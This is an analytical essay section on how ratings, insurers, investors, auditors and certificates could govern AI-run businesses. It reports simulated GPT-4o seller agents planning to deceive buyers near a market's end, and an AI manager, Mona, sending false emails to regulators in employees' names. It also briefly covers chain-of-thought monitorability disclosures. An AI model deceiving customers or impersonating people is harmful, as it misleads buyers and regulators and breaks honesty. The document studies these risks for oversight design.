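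Ratings alone might not keep autonomous sellers honest. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o ran both the buyers and the sellers. A seller earned $4 by selling a good product honestly and $6 by passing off a bad one as good. Buyers could rate sellers, but every seller planned to cheat near the end of the simulation, when a bad rating could no longer hurt. In another version, sellers could stake $8 on a claim and lose it if a buyer proved the claim false, which turned the $6 gain into a $2 loss. Misrepresented sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0 while total sales rose from 357 to 462, so the misrepresented share fell from about 13% to 3%.

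The researchers ran each version only five times, and the results varied a lot. When they told sellers that they were in a price war, stakes barely reduced cheating (8.0 misrepresented sales with stakes and 9.8 without). Stakes also depend on buyers' vigilance. A staked lie earns $6 minus $8 times the chance that a buyer challenges it, so lying earns more than the honest $4 if that chance is below 25%. A challenge cost $1 in the simulation, and shopping agents could routinely make challenges that a busy person wouldn't bother with.

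An autonomous business could stake money on a claim such as "a person reviews every refused refund". But a buyer can't tell from a refusal whether anybody reviewed it, though they can tell whether a product is bad after opening the box. To check the claim, the buyer's agent would need access to the firm's records, or to an inspector who has seen them.

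## Would business partners, insurers and investors act on it?

A supplier that ships $20,000 of goods on credit has more reason to read a six-line profile of a business than a café customer does, and it can afford to have an expert check the figures. Banks, insurers and investors are in a similar position, and they can also write conditions into a contract before they commit any money, which a café customer can't. An autonomy score that the public ignored could therefore still matter to a business that needed credit, insurance or investment.

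### The case for market governance

Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that four kinds of commercial scrutiny can govern AI alongside regulation. Insurance spreads risk and prices it. Auditing gives outsiders independently checked facts. Procurement rules turn a large buyer's requirements into a standard for its suppliers. Due diligence, meaning investors' checks before they commit money, steers capital toward well-run firms. All four depend on comparable information, so Moreira Tomei and colleagues want standardized disclosure. They expect that a firm that reduced its risks would then get cheaper capital, better terms and more contracts, and that its competitors would copy it. They don't claim that markets alone can protect society.

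They express an investor's view of an AI project as a risk-adjusted value (RAV):

RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

E(X) is the average return the investor expects, σ(X) is the standard deviation of that return, and λ is how much the investor dislikes risk. If a business is expected to earn $100,000 with a standard deviation of $40,000, and λ is 0.5, the business is worth $80,000 to the investor. If the business could show that strict spending limits had halved the standard deviation, it would be worth $90,000, even though it would earn no more on average.

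Disclosure can also make a firm less attractive. In an extension of the model, λ depends on how much less the investor knows than the firm. Ignorance may make investors cautious or, during a wave of hype, reckless. If caution raised λ to 0.8, disclosure would increase the business's value from $68,000 to $80,000. If recklessness lowered λ to 0.3, disclosure would reduce the value from $88,000 to $80,000. Moreira Tomei and colleagues plot both possibilities but don't measure which is more common. A firm that has raised money on excitement about AI probably benefits from investors' ignorance, so it has a reason not to disclose.

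Their best example is from commercial property, where some owners installed new roofs to get better rates after insurers raised premiums in areas prone to natural disasters. Their BP example is weaker. They credit investors with improving the company's governance and safety after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but investors' due diligence had not prevented the spill.

The argument needs changes to fit autonomous businesses. Most of the proposed disclosures, such as training data sources and spending on computing power, suit companies that develop AI models. Andon Market rents its model, so a supplier couldn't learn from these disclosures who approves the shop's orders. The formula also leaves out harm to outsiders unless somebody adds it, as Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge. An investor who used it would ignore the emails that Mona sent to city regulators in employees' names,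 because they cost the café nothing.

Moreira Tomei and colleagues want lighter disclosure requirements for small firms, citing research in which tripling a startup's compliance costs took its operating margin from 13% to −7%. That is reasonable, but the lighter requirements could apply to nearly all autonomous businesses, because those that exist so far are small.

### What a partner could demand

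A large buyer could ask for a supplier's profile before signing a contract and turn away firms whose reviewers miss most planted errors. It could also require a named person to confirm every order above $5,000, which would settle whether an agent's promise binds the firm. Moreira Tomei and colleagues point out that Walmart and Apple already use purchasing rules to influence their suppliers' labor conditions and product quality.

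A bank could lend on the condition that no agent spends more than $500 without a person reviewing it first. If the owner raised the limit, the bank could charge more interest or demand its money back.

Payment companies could offer an even more direct reward. They sometimes hold back part of a merchant's card sales for several months to cover refunds (a "rolling reserve"). For a shop with sales of $50,000 a month, a 10% reserve held for six months ties up $30,000. If a good record of supervision cut the reserve to 5%, the shop would have another $15,000 to spend, even if none of its customers had heard of the score. A payment company could also close the account, which would stop most online shops from trading, so a mistake in the score could shut down a well-run shop.

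These uses of an autonomy score are hypothetical, and they would mostly protect the partner. A wholesaler that gets paid for 3,000 rubber gloves has no reason to object to the order. A bank wants its loan repaid and may not care whether job applicants know that an AI is interviewing them.

### Cybersecurity ratings as a working model

Companies already use ratings this way for cybersecurity. Firms such as BitSight and SecurityScorecard grade how well other organizations protect their networks, often without asking them. Parsley (2017), in *What's your cybersecurity rating?*, explains that the raters automatically collect data on the public-facing parts of a company's network and turn it into a score or a probability of loss. By 2017 banks were using these ratings to vet companies in mergers, and insurers were using them to price cyber policies, so a company could pay more for insurance because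 of a rating it had never seen.

There is some evidence that outside data can predict breaches. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Yang Liu and colleagues collected 258 externally visible features of organizations' networks, such as misconfigured servers and outgoing spam. They trained a model on these features and tested it against reports of real incidents. It flagged 90% of the organizations that had an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of those that did not. The researchers used their own model, so the result doesn't show that commercial scores predict breaches as well.

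Even a model this accurate would produce many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 suppliers will have a breach this year. The model would flag 45 of them, but also 95 of the other 950. Only about a third of the flagged suppliers (45 of 140) would have a breach. A buyer could sensibly ask all 140 further questions, but dropping them all would mostly punish firms that would not have had a breach.

Rated companies complained that the methods were opaque and the scores sometimes wrong. Parsley mentions a British company that spent "days" arguing with a rater over supposed errors. The company wanted to stay anonymous and published nothing about its cybersecurity. Parsley observes that this kind of silence had created the demand for outside ratings.

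In 2017 the US Chamber of Commerce and more than two dozen companies, including JPMorgan and Starbucks, responded with a set of principles. *Principles for fair and accurate security ratings* (Voci, 2022) gives a later version that several raters also support. Under the principles, a rated organization can see its rating and the data that change it, challenge errors, and have the rating marked as disputed until the rater resolves the challenge. Raters should validate their methods and give notice before changing them. A rating should not depend on whether the organization is a paying customer. Any scheme has to address this issue when it decides who pays the rater.

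Most of these rules would suit an autonomy score, but one conflicts with making the score public: "Rating companies should not publicize an individual organization's rating." Cybersecurity ratings put pressure on firms through insurers and business partners who obtain the score, while the public rarely sees it. Secrecy helps because detailed findings could aid attackers, just as a published refund limit could aid cheats. But a secret score would be useless to job applicants and most customers.

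An autonomy score would also be harder to build from outside, because a scan that can find a badly configured server can't show whether a manager read an order before approving it. A rater could make test purchases, dispute a charge and time the replies. An answer within one second at 3 a.m. almost certainly came from a machine, but a firm could program a delay. The rater would still need the firm's logs to see who approves payments. Some firms might share them to avoid an unflattering estimate.

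### How a premium turns risk into a price

An insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim times its average cost. If 2% of shops have a $200,000 claim each year, the expected loss is $4,000 per shop. The insurer adds its expenses, some profit and a cushion for bad years, and might charge $5,500. If a shop could prove that it had halved its chance of a claim, its expected loss would fall to $2,000, and the insurer could charge about $2,000 less.

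The insurer needs a lot of data to know that the rate is 2%. Suppose it has watched 100 shops for a year and two have made claims. The true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 7%, which puts the expected loss between $500 and $14,000. With 200 claims from 10,000 shops, the range for the expected loss would narrow to between $3,500 and $4,600. Nobody has records on close to 10,000 autonomous businesses. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, says that insurers have little loss history to model even for AI in general.

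Waiting for more claims may not help insurers price policies, because agents are changing quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, claims from a year ago came from agents that could handle tasks only an eighth as long as today's agents can. The paper suggests that insurers base prices partly on tests of the agents and on a business's safeguards. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) explores a similar approach, linking agents' observed behavior to the losses an insurer would have to pay for.

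An autonomy profile could supply some of this information. The size of a possible loss depends partly on how much an agent can spend before a person checks its activity and how long a person needs to halt all the agents. The percentage of decisions that agents make alone would be less useful, because an insurer pays for the dollars lost regardless of how many decisions were involved.

A discount on insurance will often be too small to change what a firm does. Suppose an agent's bad payments would cost an insurer $10,000 a year without review. A reviewer who prevented 80% of those losses would save the insurer $8,000, so the premium could fall by about that much. But at $4,000 a month, the reviewer would cost the firm $48,000 a year. The discount would cover that only if the losses were at least six times as large. Insurers could therefore have much more influence over a firm that moves millions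 of dollars than over a small shop.

### When every policy pays out at once

Insurance works best when claims are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 100 shops, each with a 2% chance a year of a $200,000 claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect two a year, and the chance of ten or more is below 1 in 20,000. Now suppose all 100 shops run on the same model, and each year there is a 2% chance of a fault that affects them all. The average is still two claims a year, but in a year when the fault occurs, the insurer owes $20 million and, at $5,500 per shop, has collected only $550,000 in premiums.

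Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so shared failures are a realistic worry. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, consider them the clearest new problem that AI poses for insurers. A shared fault can also originate outside the model. Zinner (2026), in *How Fast Can an Agent-Run Company Grow?*, imagines a software firm whose agents copy a faulty published example into several customers' accounting systems. The agents then base their tests on the same example, so the tests don't catch the fault.

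A score for each firm would not show this risk, because two shops could both have excellent supervision and still fail on the same day. An insurer would also want to know which models, suppliers and software components each firm depends on, and a profile could easily list them.

### Coverage and exclusions in 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so insurers could have to pay for AI losses they had never priced, a problem the industry calls "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes a broader exclusion from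 the insurer Berkley for policies covering directors and professional errors. It applies to almost any use of AI.

Nobody yet knows how many insurers will adopt the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected insurers to quickly add some version to most kinds of policy. But she thought competition might lead some to cover the risk for an extra premium. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

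An AI exclusion could affect an autonomous business much more than an ordinary one. Suppose a customer at Andon Market trips over a box that Luna told an attendant to leave by the door. A human manager's mistake would normally be covered, but an insurer could argue that this injury arose out of generative AI. When agents make most of the decisions, the insurer could make the same argument about most accidents. A published score of 97% would support that argument, which gives firms another reason not to publish one. No leading court case has settled how broadly the exclusions apply.

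Exclusions also treat careful and reckless firms alike. A firm with money still has a reason to be careful, since it would have to pay for any damage itself, but its insurer no longer has a reason to inspect its controls or reward good ones. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard exclusions, argues that without them underwriters might refuse to insure the business at all. He may be right, but an autonomous business would then have no insurance for losses caused by its management.

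Some insurers sell AI cover. Munich Re has insured against declining model performance since 2018, and the specialist firms Armilla and AIUC entered the market in 2025. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that different insurers focused on different types of AI risk, such as false outputs or deepfakes. The researchers relied largely on public marketing material, so their results reflect what insurers say they cover and may overstate what insurers would pay.

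A firm can't count on its model's developer to pay either. *Gallagher Re*, an article on a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, says AI vendors often cap their liability, which leaves businesses that use their products exposed to third-party claims.

Insurers may also have a poor idea of how their customers manage AI. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is only suggestive, but a good profile could close a gap like this. Trout works for AIUC, and Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes that AIUC would benefit if more businesses bought specialist AI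 cover.

### What investors learn now

Companies listed in the United States must disclose what is material, meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important. They file an annual report, the 10-K, and announce major events on the 8-K, usually within four business days. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) add a section to the 10-K on how the company uses and oversees AI, and an item to the 8-K for AI incidents. The proposal is modeled on a 2023 cybersecurity rule, which the paper says made incident reports faster and easier to compare.

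Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings by 1,741 companies. Of the 7,440 filings with enough text to classify, a language model labeled 67% positive, 18% negative and 15% neutral. The high share of positive filings is consistent with companies hiding bad news but doesn't prove it, because companies routinely use 8-Ks to announce deals. A list of serious AI failures that companies never reported would be stronger evidence.

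The proposed trigger for reporting AI incidents would work well for a large autonomous business. A company would report an incident if it meaningfully affected operations, customers, compliance or financial results. One example in the proposal is losing access to an outside model that a product depends on. That might disable a chatbot at an ordinary retailer, but the café would lose its manager if Google withdrew the model behind Mona.

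But small private firms would stay outside the system. Strauss and colleagues would make private companies register if they raised over $1 billion or had more than 250 shareholders. That rule would cover the big AI labs but not a shop with a $100,000 budget. A listed company could also own a hundred such shops without disclosing any of them, if none was large enough to matter to its investors.

*AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) is a draft from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups. The recommendations are voluntary and take a wider view, covering effects on people, society and the environment as well as financial effects on the company. Mona's false emails could therefore count even if they cost investors nothing. The draft groups disclosures under governance, strategy, risk management and metrics. Partnership on AI warns that many effects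 of AI don't suit numerical measurement, and that numbers are often useful only with an explanation. That supports using a short profile with plain statements rather than a single score.

The draft also rates how widely different audiences use various documents. "Primary" means widely used by an audience, "relevant" means often used, and "limited" means used by only some of the audience.

| Document | Investors | Business clients and developers | Insurers |
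|---|---|---|---|
| Securities filings | Primary | Limited | Primary |
| Descriptions of AI models and systems | Relevant | Primary | Primary |
| Voluntary AI reports | Relevant | Relevant | Limited |
| Incident reports | Limited | Primary | Primary |

Partnership on AI based these ratings on general judgment rather than measurement. If they are right, insurers would be less interested in a voluntary autonomy score than in a record of what had gone wrong, though a profile could include both.

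Large companies currently say little about human oversight of AI. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) examined 2,972 companies around the world and found that 43.7% publicly said they had an AI strategy, but only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a person oversees AI systems. A language model extracted most of the data from public documents, and analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample. Because the figures cover only what companies report, some companies may have an oversight policy they don't mention, and others may report one that nobody follows. Investors evidently haven't put enough pressure on companies to get most of them to report such a policy.

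### When the AI is a call center

Investors have sometimes paid for automation that didn't exist. Nate was a shopping app marketed as using AI to complete purchases on any website with a single tap. In April 2025 the US Department of Justice charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. Prosecutors alleged he had raised more than $40 million by claiming the app was automated, when its automation rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines were completing the purchases by hand. If the allegations are true, an autonomy score based on accurate records would have been close to zero.

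Presto Automation, a listed company, sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto had claimed the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, when the vast majority of orders needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had misrepresented how they used AI.

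These cases show that authorities can punish AI-washing without an autonomy score, and that fraud law covers private firms such as Nate. But the authorities acted after investors had put in their money. Strauss and colleagues count 7 class actions by investors over misleading statements about AI in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in the part of 2025 they covered. They call the rise "near exponential", but two full years and part of a third are limited evidence for that.

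Insurance is unlikely to help victims of AI-washing. Leung and colleagues class it with intentional acts, which insurers have long refused to cover. But an auditor could catch much of it fairly easily. Payments to hundreds of contractors show up in a firm's accounts, and people take longer than software to fill in a form.

### One firm, two stories

The same firm can have reasons to overstate its autonomy to investors and understate it to customers. Investors may like autonomy because a business without staff can grow cheaply. Suppose a firm has sales of $1 million a year, and investors value a staffed service at one year's sales and an automated one at eight. Convincing them that agents do the work would add $7 million to the firm's value. Its customers, however, may trust it less or buy less from it once they learn that AI is involved, as many people do. If its insurer excludes AI-related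 claims, the firm also has a reason to play down its agents.

None of the firms described so far has clearly given investors one account of its automation and customers another. Nate allegedly exaggerated its automation to investors, but it also advertised AI to its users. Skyfall comes closest, because it pitches full autonomy to founders and does not name its businesses.

A firm could even tell both stories without lying. In the earlier example, agents make 97% of the business's decisions alone, while people approve 90% of its spending. The owner could give investors the first figure and customers the second. Both are true, so a law against fraud might not prevent this. The second figure would also mean little if the approvals were a formality.

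Publishing one profile for every audience would make this much harder, because the firm would have to use the same formula for everyone, and an investor could see the line about human approval beside the line about agents. Without a public profile, an insurer could still ask for the firm's investor presentation and compare it with the firm's application for cover.

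## Who would produce the ratings, and could they be trusted?

Somebody would have to compile a profile that every audience can read. The firm could compile it or pay an outside rater. Insurers and investors could pay a rater instead, a government body could inspect firms, or a university or non-profit could publish an index. All of these raters would depend on the firm's records, but some would gain much more than others from a flattering result.

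Self-reporting is the cheapest option, and a firm knows things about itself that no outsider can find. But the firm also has the most to gain from making its figures look better than they are. In an autonomous business, the agents described in the report would probably also write it. A self-report is therefore more useful as evidence for an outside rater than as a rating.

### When the rated firm pays

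Economists have studied this problem most closely in credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower usually pays for the rating. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to many complex investments that later collapsed. An analyst at one agency wrote in an email that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The profits of Moody's, one of the largest agencies, tripled between 2002 and 2006.

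*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models how this happens. An agency examines an investment and shows the seller the rating it proposes. The seller pays only if it wants that rating published, and can otherwise try another agency. Some investors see through inflated ratings, while others take them at face value. The agency weighs the fee for a good rating against the damage to its reputation if the investment fails. As a hypothetical example, if a flattering rating brings in $10,000 and exposure would cost the agency $100,000 in future business, inflating the rating is profitable on average when the chance of exposure is below 10%. Rating inflation is therefore worse in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail. Agencies also inflate ratings more for clients who bring in a lot of business.

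Bolton and colleagues cite evidence that fits this account. Ratings of mortgage-backed securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom, and when agencies adjusted the results of their own risk models, they tended to raise the ratings.

Published ratings can be too high even if every rater is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp showed in 2009 that sellers can shop around for a good rating, and that noisier information gives them more opportunity to do so. If each rater independently has a 20% chance of mistakenly approving a badly supervised firm, a bad firm that approaches five raters has a 67% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.8⁵). It can publish that approval and withhold the other results. Autonomy is hard to measure, so raters would make many mistakes that firms could exploit.

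More competition among raters can make this worse. In Bolton and colleagues' model, one agency often serves investors better than two, because a second agency gives sellers another chance at a good rating. They propose that sellers pay before they see the rating and that agencies publish every rating they produce. They also want oversight of the agencies' methods, since a rater paid regardless of the result has less reason to do careful work. All three rules would suit an autonomy score.

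### What the payer wants to know

If users pay, a rater no longer has to please the firm, but its rating may measure something different from one the firm would pay for. *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) models a firm whose value depends partly on its prospects and partly on the effort of an insider, such as a founder who may sell early. A rater has information about both. Investors want to trade profitably, and in the model they can already predict the insider's effort, so a rater that works for them reports only on the firm's prospects. The insider will pay for a rating that combines prospects and effort, because extra effort then raises the price of the insider's shares.

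The rating that is most informative about the firm's value therefore gives the insider the least incentive to increase that value. In an autonomous business, the insider's effort might correspond to the owner's work supervising the agents. Making investors pay for ratings could eliminate rating inflation but reduce the owner's incentive to supervise well.

This is a useful warning, but the model leaves out rating inflation, and it depends on a market price for the insider's shares, which Andon Market doesn't have. Even at small firms, whoever pays the rater chooses what it looks at. Subscribers may also want to keep the results to themselves, as they do with cybersecurity ratings. Someone else would have to fund the rating of facts that matter mainly to people with no budget for ratings, such as job applicants.

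### How Gujarat got more honest audits

An experiment in India found that the same auditors can report much more truthfully under different rules. Since 1996, many heavily polluting factories in the state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor each year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the regulator. The state's High Court introduced the audits because it thought government inspections were failing, so public inspectors are not a guaranteed solution either.

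Under the rules, auditors who filed false reports could lose their licenses. But factories reported paying an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. The experiment ran for two years and made four changes:

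- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

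Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, much as restaurant scores in Los Angeles clustered at 90. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and were more truthful under the new ones, so the reform did not simply attract more honest people. Factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

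Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The changes probably depended on each other. Assigning auditors at random achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for measurements, and repeat visits don't help much if a factory can still hire the most lenient auditor.

The factories also faced a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity. It saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, which probably explains why the dirtiest plants improved most. The experiment is strong evidence about how to get honest reports, but it does not show that customers would have had the same effect as the regulator.

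A scheme for rating autonomous businesses could copy this design. Each firm would pay a set fee into a pool, and the pool's administrator would choose the auditor and pay them from it. If a second auditor independently rechecked a random 20% of findings, and the first auditor had falsified ten, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of the ten was rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Someone would have to make firms join, since the badly run ones would rather choose their own auditor. A payment company could require it by contract, but it earns fees from these firms and would lose money if bad ratings drove away their customers, so it should have no say in the results.

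### Why honest raters disagree

Independent raters may still contradict each other. Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings score companies on matters such as pollution, treatment of workers and board conduct. Investors pay for them, so companies can't shop for a good one as borrowers do with credit ratings. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters' scores for 924 companies and found that the correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that the scores moved exactly together. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99.

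To find out why, they sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and divided the disagreement into three parts. The last column of the table shows how each part might appear in ratings of autonomy.

| Source of disagreement | Share | ESG example | Autonomy equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement: raters measure the same thing differently | 56% | Judging labor practices by staff turnover or by court cases | Counting agents' decisions by number or by value |
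| Scope: raters cover different things | 38% | Only one rater considers lobbying | Only one rater includes decisions made by contractors |
| Weight: raters disagree about what matters most | 6% | Labor practices count for more than lobbying | Hiring counts for more than refunds |

Agreeing on weights would therefore do little to make ESG ratings more alike. Autonomy raters could face an even bigger measurement problem. Two raters who agreed completely about what they were trying to measure would still give the earlier firm very different scores if one measured autonomy by count (97%) and the other by value (10%).

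Berg and colleagues also found that a rater who gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores. A rater impressed by Andon Labs' openness about its failures might give it too much credit for supervising its agents.

Disagreement among raters also weakens a firm's incentive to improve. If one rater gives a firm a higher score for having more purchases approved and another ignores approvals, the owner can't tell whether hiring a reviewer is worth the money, and may do nothing.

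A later article, also called *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, 2025), explains that ESG ratings will keep diverging because, unlike credit ratings, they have no single measurable outcome. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, but no event will ever show whether a firm was really 70% autonomous. Some lines of a profile do have a right answer, such as whether a reviewer caught a planted error. Raters are more likely to agree on those lines, which is another reason to prefer such lines to an overall percentage.

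Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose imposing one official formula for ESG ratings because it would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate. They think the existing ratings contain useful information despite the noise. Berg favors standardizing what companies disclose but not how raters interpret it. For autonomous businesses, that would mean common rules about what counts as a decision and how to record an approval. Raters could then disagree about what the records imply, and readers could see why they disagreed.

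AI researchers already face the same difficulty. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) concerns what AI developers should publish about how well people can monitor their models' written reasoning. It scores possible measures from 1 to 5 but defines only 1 and 5, so scores of 2, 3 and 4 depend on the judgment of the two authors who assigned them. An autonomy scale with the same gap would be least reliable in the middle, where many firms would probably fall.

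### An index of AI developers

The closest thing to a public rating of AI companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team of university researchers has published since 2023. It covers developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Participation is voluntary, and the index measures how much these companies disclose, not how autonomous they are.

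*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They probably agreed so often partly because checking whether a company has published something is easier than judging what its software could do.

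The companies then had a chance to respond, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. Responding let them correct mistakes and supply missing information, but the process also favored companies with staff available to respond. A small autonomous business might have only an agent to argue its case.

In 2025, scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, with an average of 41. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but these figures are not directly comparable because the researchers made the test harder, changed which companies they covered, and used 55 completely new indicators out of 100. Of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, seven scored lower in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95.

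Some of these companies did much better on another scorecard. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, gave several models from Google, Meta and OpenAI 31 out of 42 points for transparency, or 74%. The index gave the same companies 41, 31 and 35 out of 100. Both results may be right, because the two schemes used different criteria and mostly covered different models. A buyer who saw only one of them could still draw the wrong conclusion about a company.

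In 2024, 14 companies wrote reports for the index, but in 2025 only 7 of the 23 that the researchers contacted agreed to. One that declined said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a company that sells to businesses. That excuse is weak, because the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

The researchers used public information to write reports for six of the companies that had declined to write their own. Those six scored about half as much on average as the companies that did. Part of the gap may reflect real secrecy, but part arises because outsiders can't find facts that exist only inside a company. Any outside rating of autonomous businesses would have this weakness. Leaving out the firms that refuse would be worse, because firms could then easily avoid a bad score by refusing.

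### An AI evaluator

Wan and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could do the research on the same six companies. On an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information the human team had missed, and on an average of 8 it missed information the team had found. It did best when the facts were scattered across many pages and worst when it had to read a few technical documents closely. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so experts had to check everything it found.

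The agent ran on a model from Anthropic, one of the six companies. The human checks limited any bias. But a fully automated rater of autonomous businesses could easily run on the same model as the firm it was rating, and might then miss the same mistakes that the firm's agents miss. Using a different model and having people recheck a random sample would be safer. With those precautions, AI could make audits affordable for firms as small as the Stockholm café.

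### Did publication change what companies did?

The index has led companies to publish more at times. In 2024, they released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025, some described for the first time how they prevent theft of their models. However, a company can get credit for disclosing a fact one year and stop publishing it the next. In 2025, for example, OpenAI no longer named its computing provider, and AI21 Labs no longer reported the energy used in training.

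Wan and colleagues see the high scores of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs as evidence that the index can improve incentives. That is plausible, but there is no comparison group, and these companies may have disclosed more because their business customers wanted it. Companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, more than twice the average for those that sell to both businesses and consumers.

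None of this shows that companies collected data more carefully or built safer models. *Silent Updates* (2026), a scorecard of AI providers' disclosures, says a low score means the public can't verify something, not that the provider has behaved badly. A high score can't prove good conduct either. An index of autonomous businesses should therefore report separately whether a firm has published a claim and whether anyone has checked it.

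### Certificates for agents

Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate", which would state the highest of their five levels at which an agent may operate. The process has five steps:

1. The developer gives an outside body a private copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a set of evidence that the agent works at a given level and no higher.
2. The outside body runs its own private tests.
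3. If the agent passes, the body issues a certificate for that level. Otherwise, the developer revises the agent or the case and tries again.
4. The certificate is stored with the agent's technical details, where developers and other agents can read it.
5. The developer renews the certificate if the agent's model, tools or working environment change.

Shopping agents could check such certificates automatically before ordering. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. But if developers could choose the company and pay it directly, the incentive to inflate ratings would return.

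Feng and colleagues also suggest a way to determine an agent's level. A tester first lets the agent attempt some tasks alone. If it succeeds often enough, it is at level 5, the most autonomous. If not, the tester repeats the tasks with more and more human help until the agent succeeds, then assigns a level based on a log of that help.

This test measures how much help an agent needs, but the public wants to know how much it gets. An incompetent agent would fail without help and receive a low autonomy level, even if its owner planned to let it run a shop unsupervised. That firm would be more dangerous than a reader of its certificate would expect. The test also conflicts with the researchers' own principle that autonomy is separate from ability.

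A certificate for an agent would help but would not be enough for a whole firm. Level 4 means a person approves important actions, but the certificate can't show whether the approver at a particular café reads what they approve. Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent rubber-stamping. A certificate for an agent system like Steve, which changes its own setup, might also need renewing every few days. It would be cheaper to certify the limits that the system can't change, such as its spending cap, and check the rest through records.

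### What an auditor could check

An auditor would start with the agents' logs, but the firm could edit them. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes logs that nobody can alter, with signatures from secure hardware and a separate body to verify the agents' work. The paper comes from a foundation promoting its own blockchain system, but a firm could adopt the basic idea without a blockchain by sending a copy of each entry to an outside archive as the agent acts. Even a log that nobody can alter may be incomplete, because an owner can phone a manager without leaving a record.

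Bank records can reveal entries missing from a business's log. If the bank shows 1,000 payments and the log shows 940, the auditor can ask about the other 60. But bank records don't show who made a decision.

An auditor can cover some of these gaps with spot checks.

| Claim | Possible check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agents made 970 of 1,000 purchases alone | Match the log to bank payments | Instructions given by telephone |
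| A person reviews large payments | Plant errors and examine approval times | Extra care during the audit |
| Customers can reach a person | Make complaints as an ordinary customer | Poor service in other languages |
| The owner can halt all agents in three hours | Order a stop without warning | Agents run by a contractor |

Simple arithmetic can also expose a false claim. If one employee supposedly reviewed 2,000 payments in an eight-hour day, each review took about 14 seconds on average, which is too little time to check a new supplier's contract.

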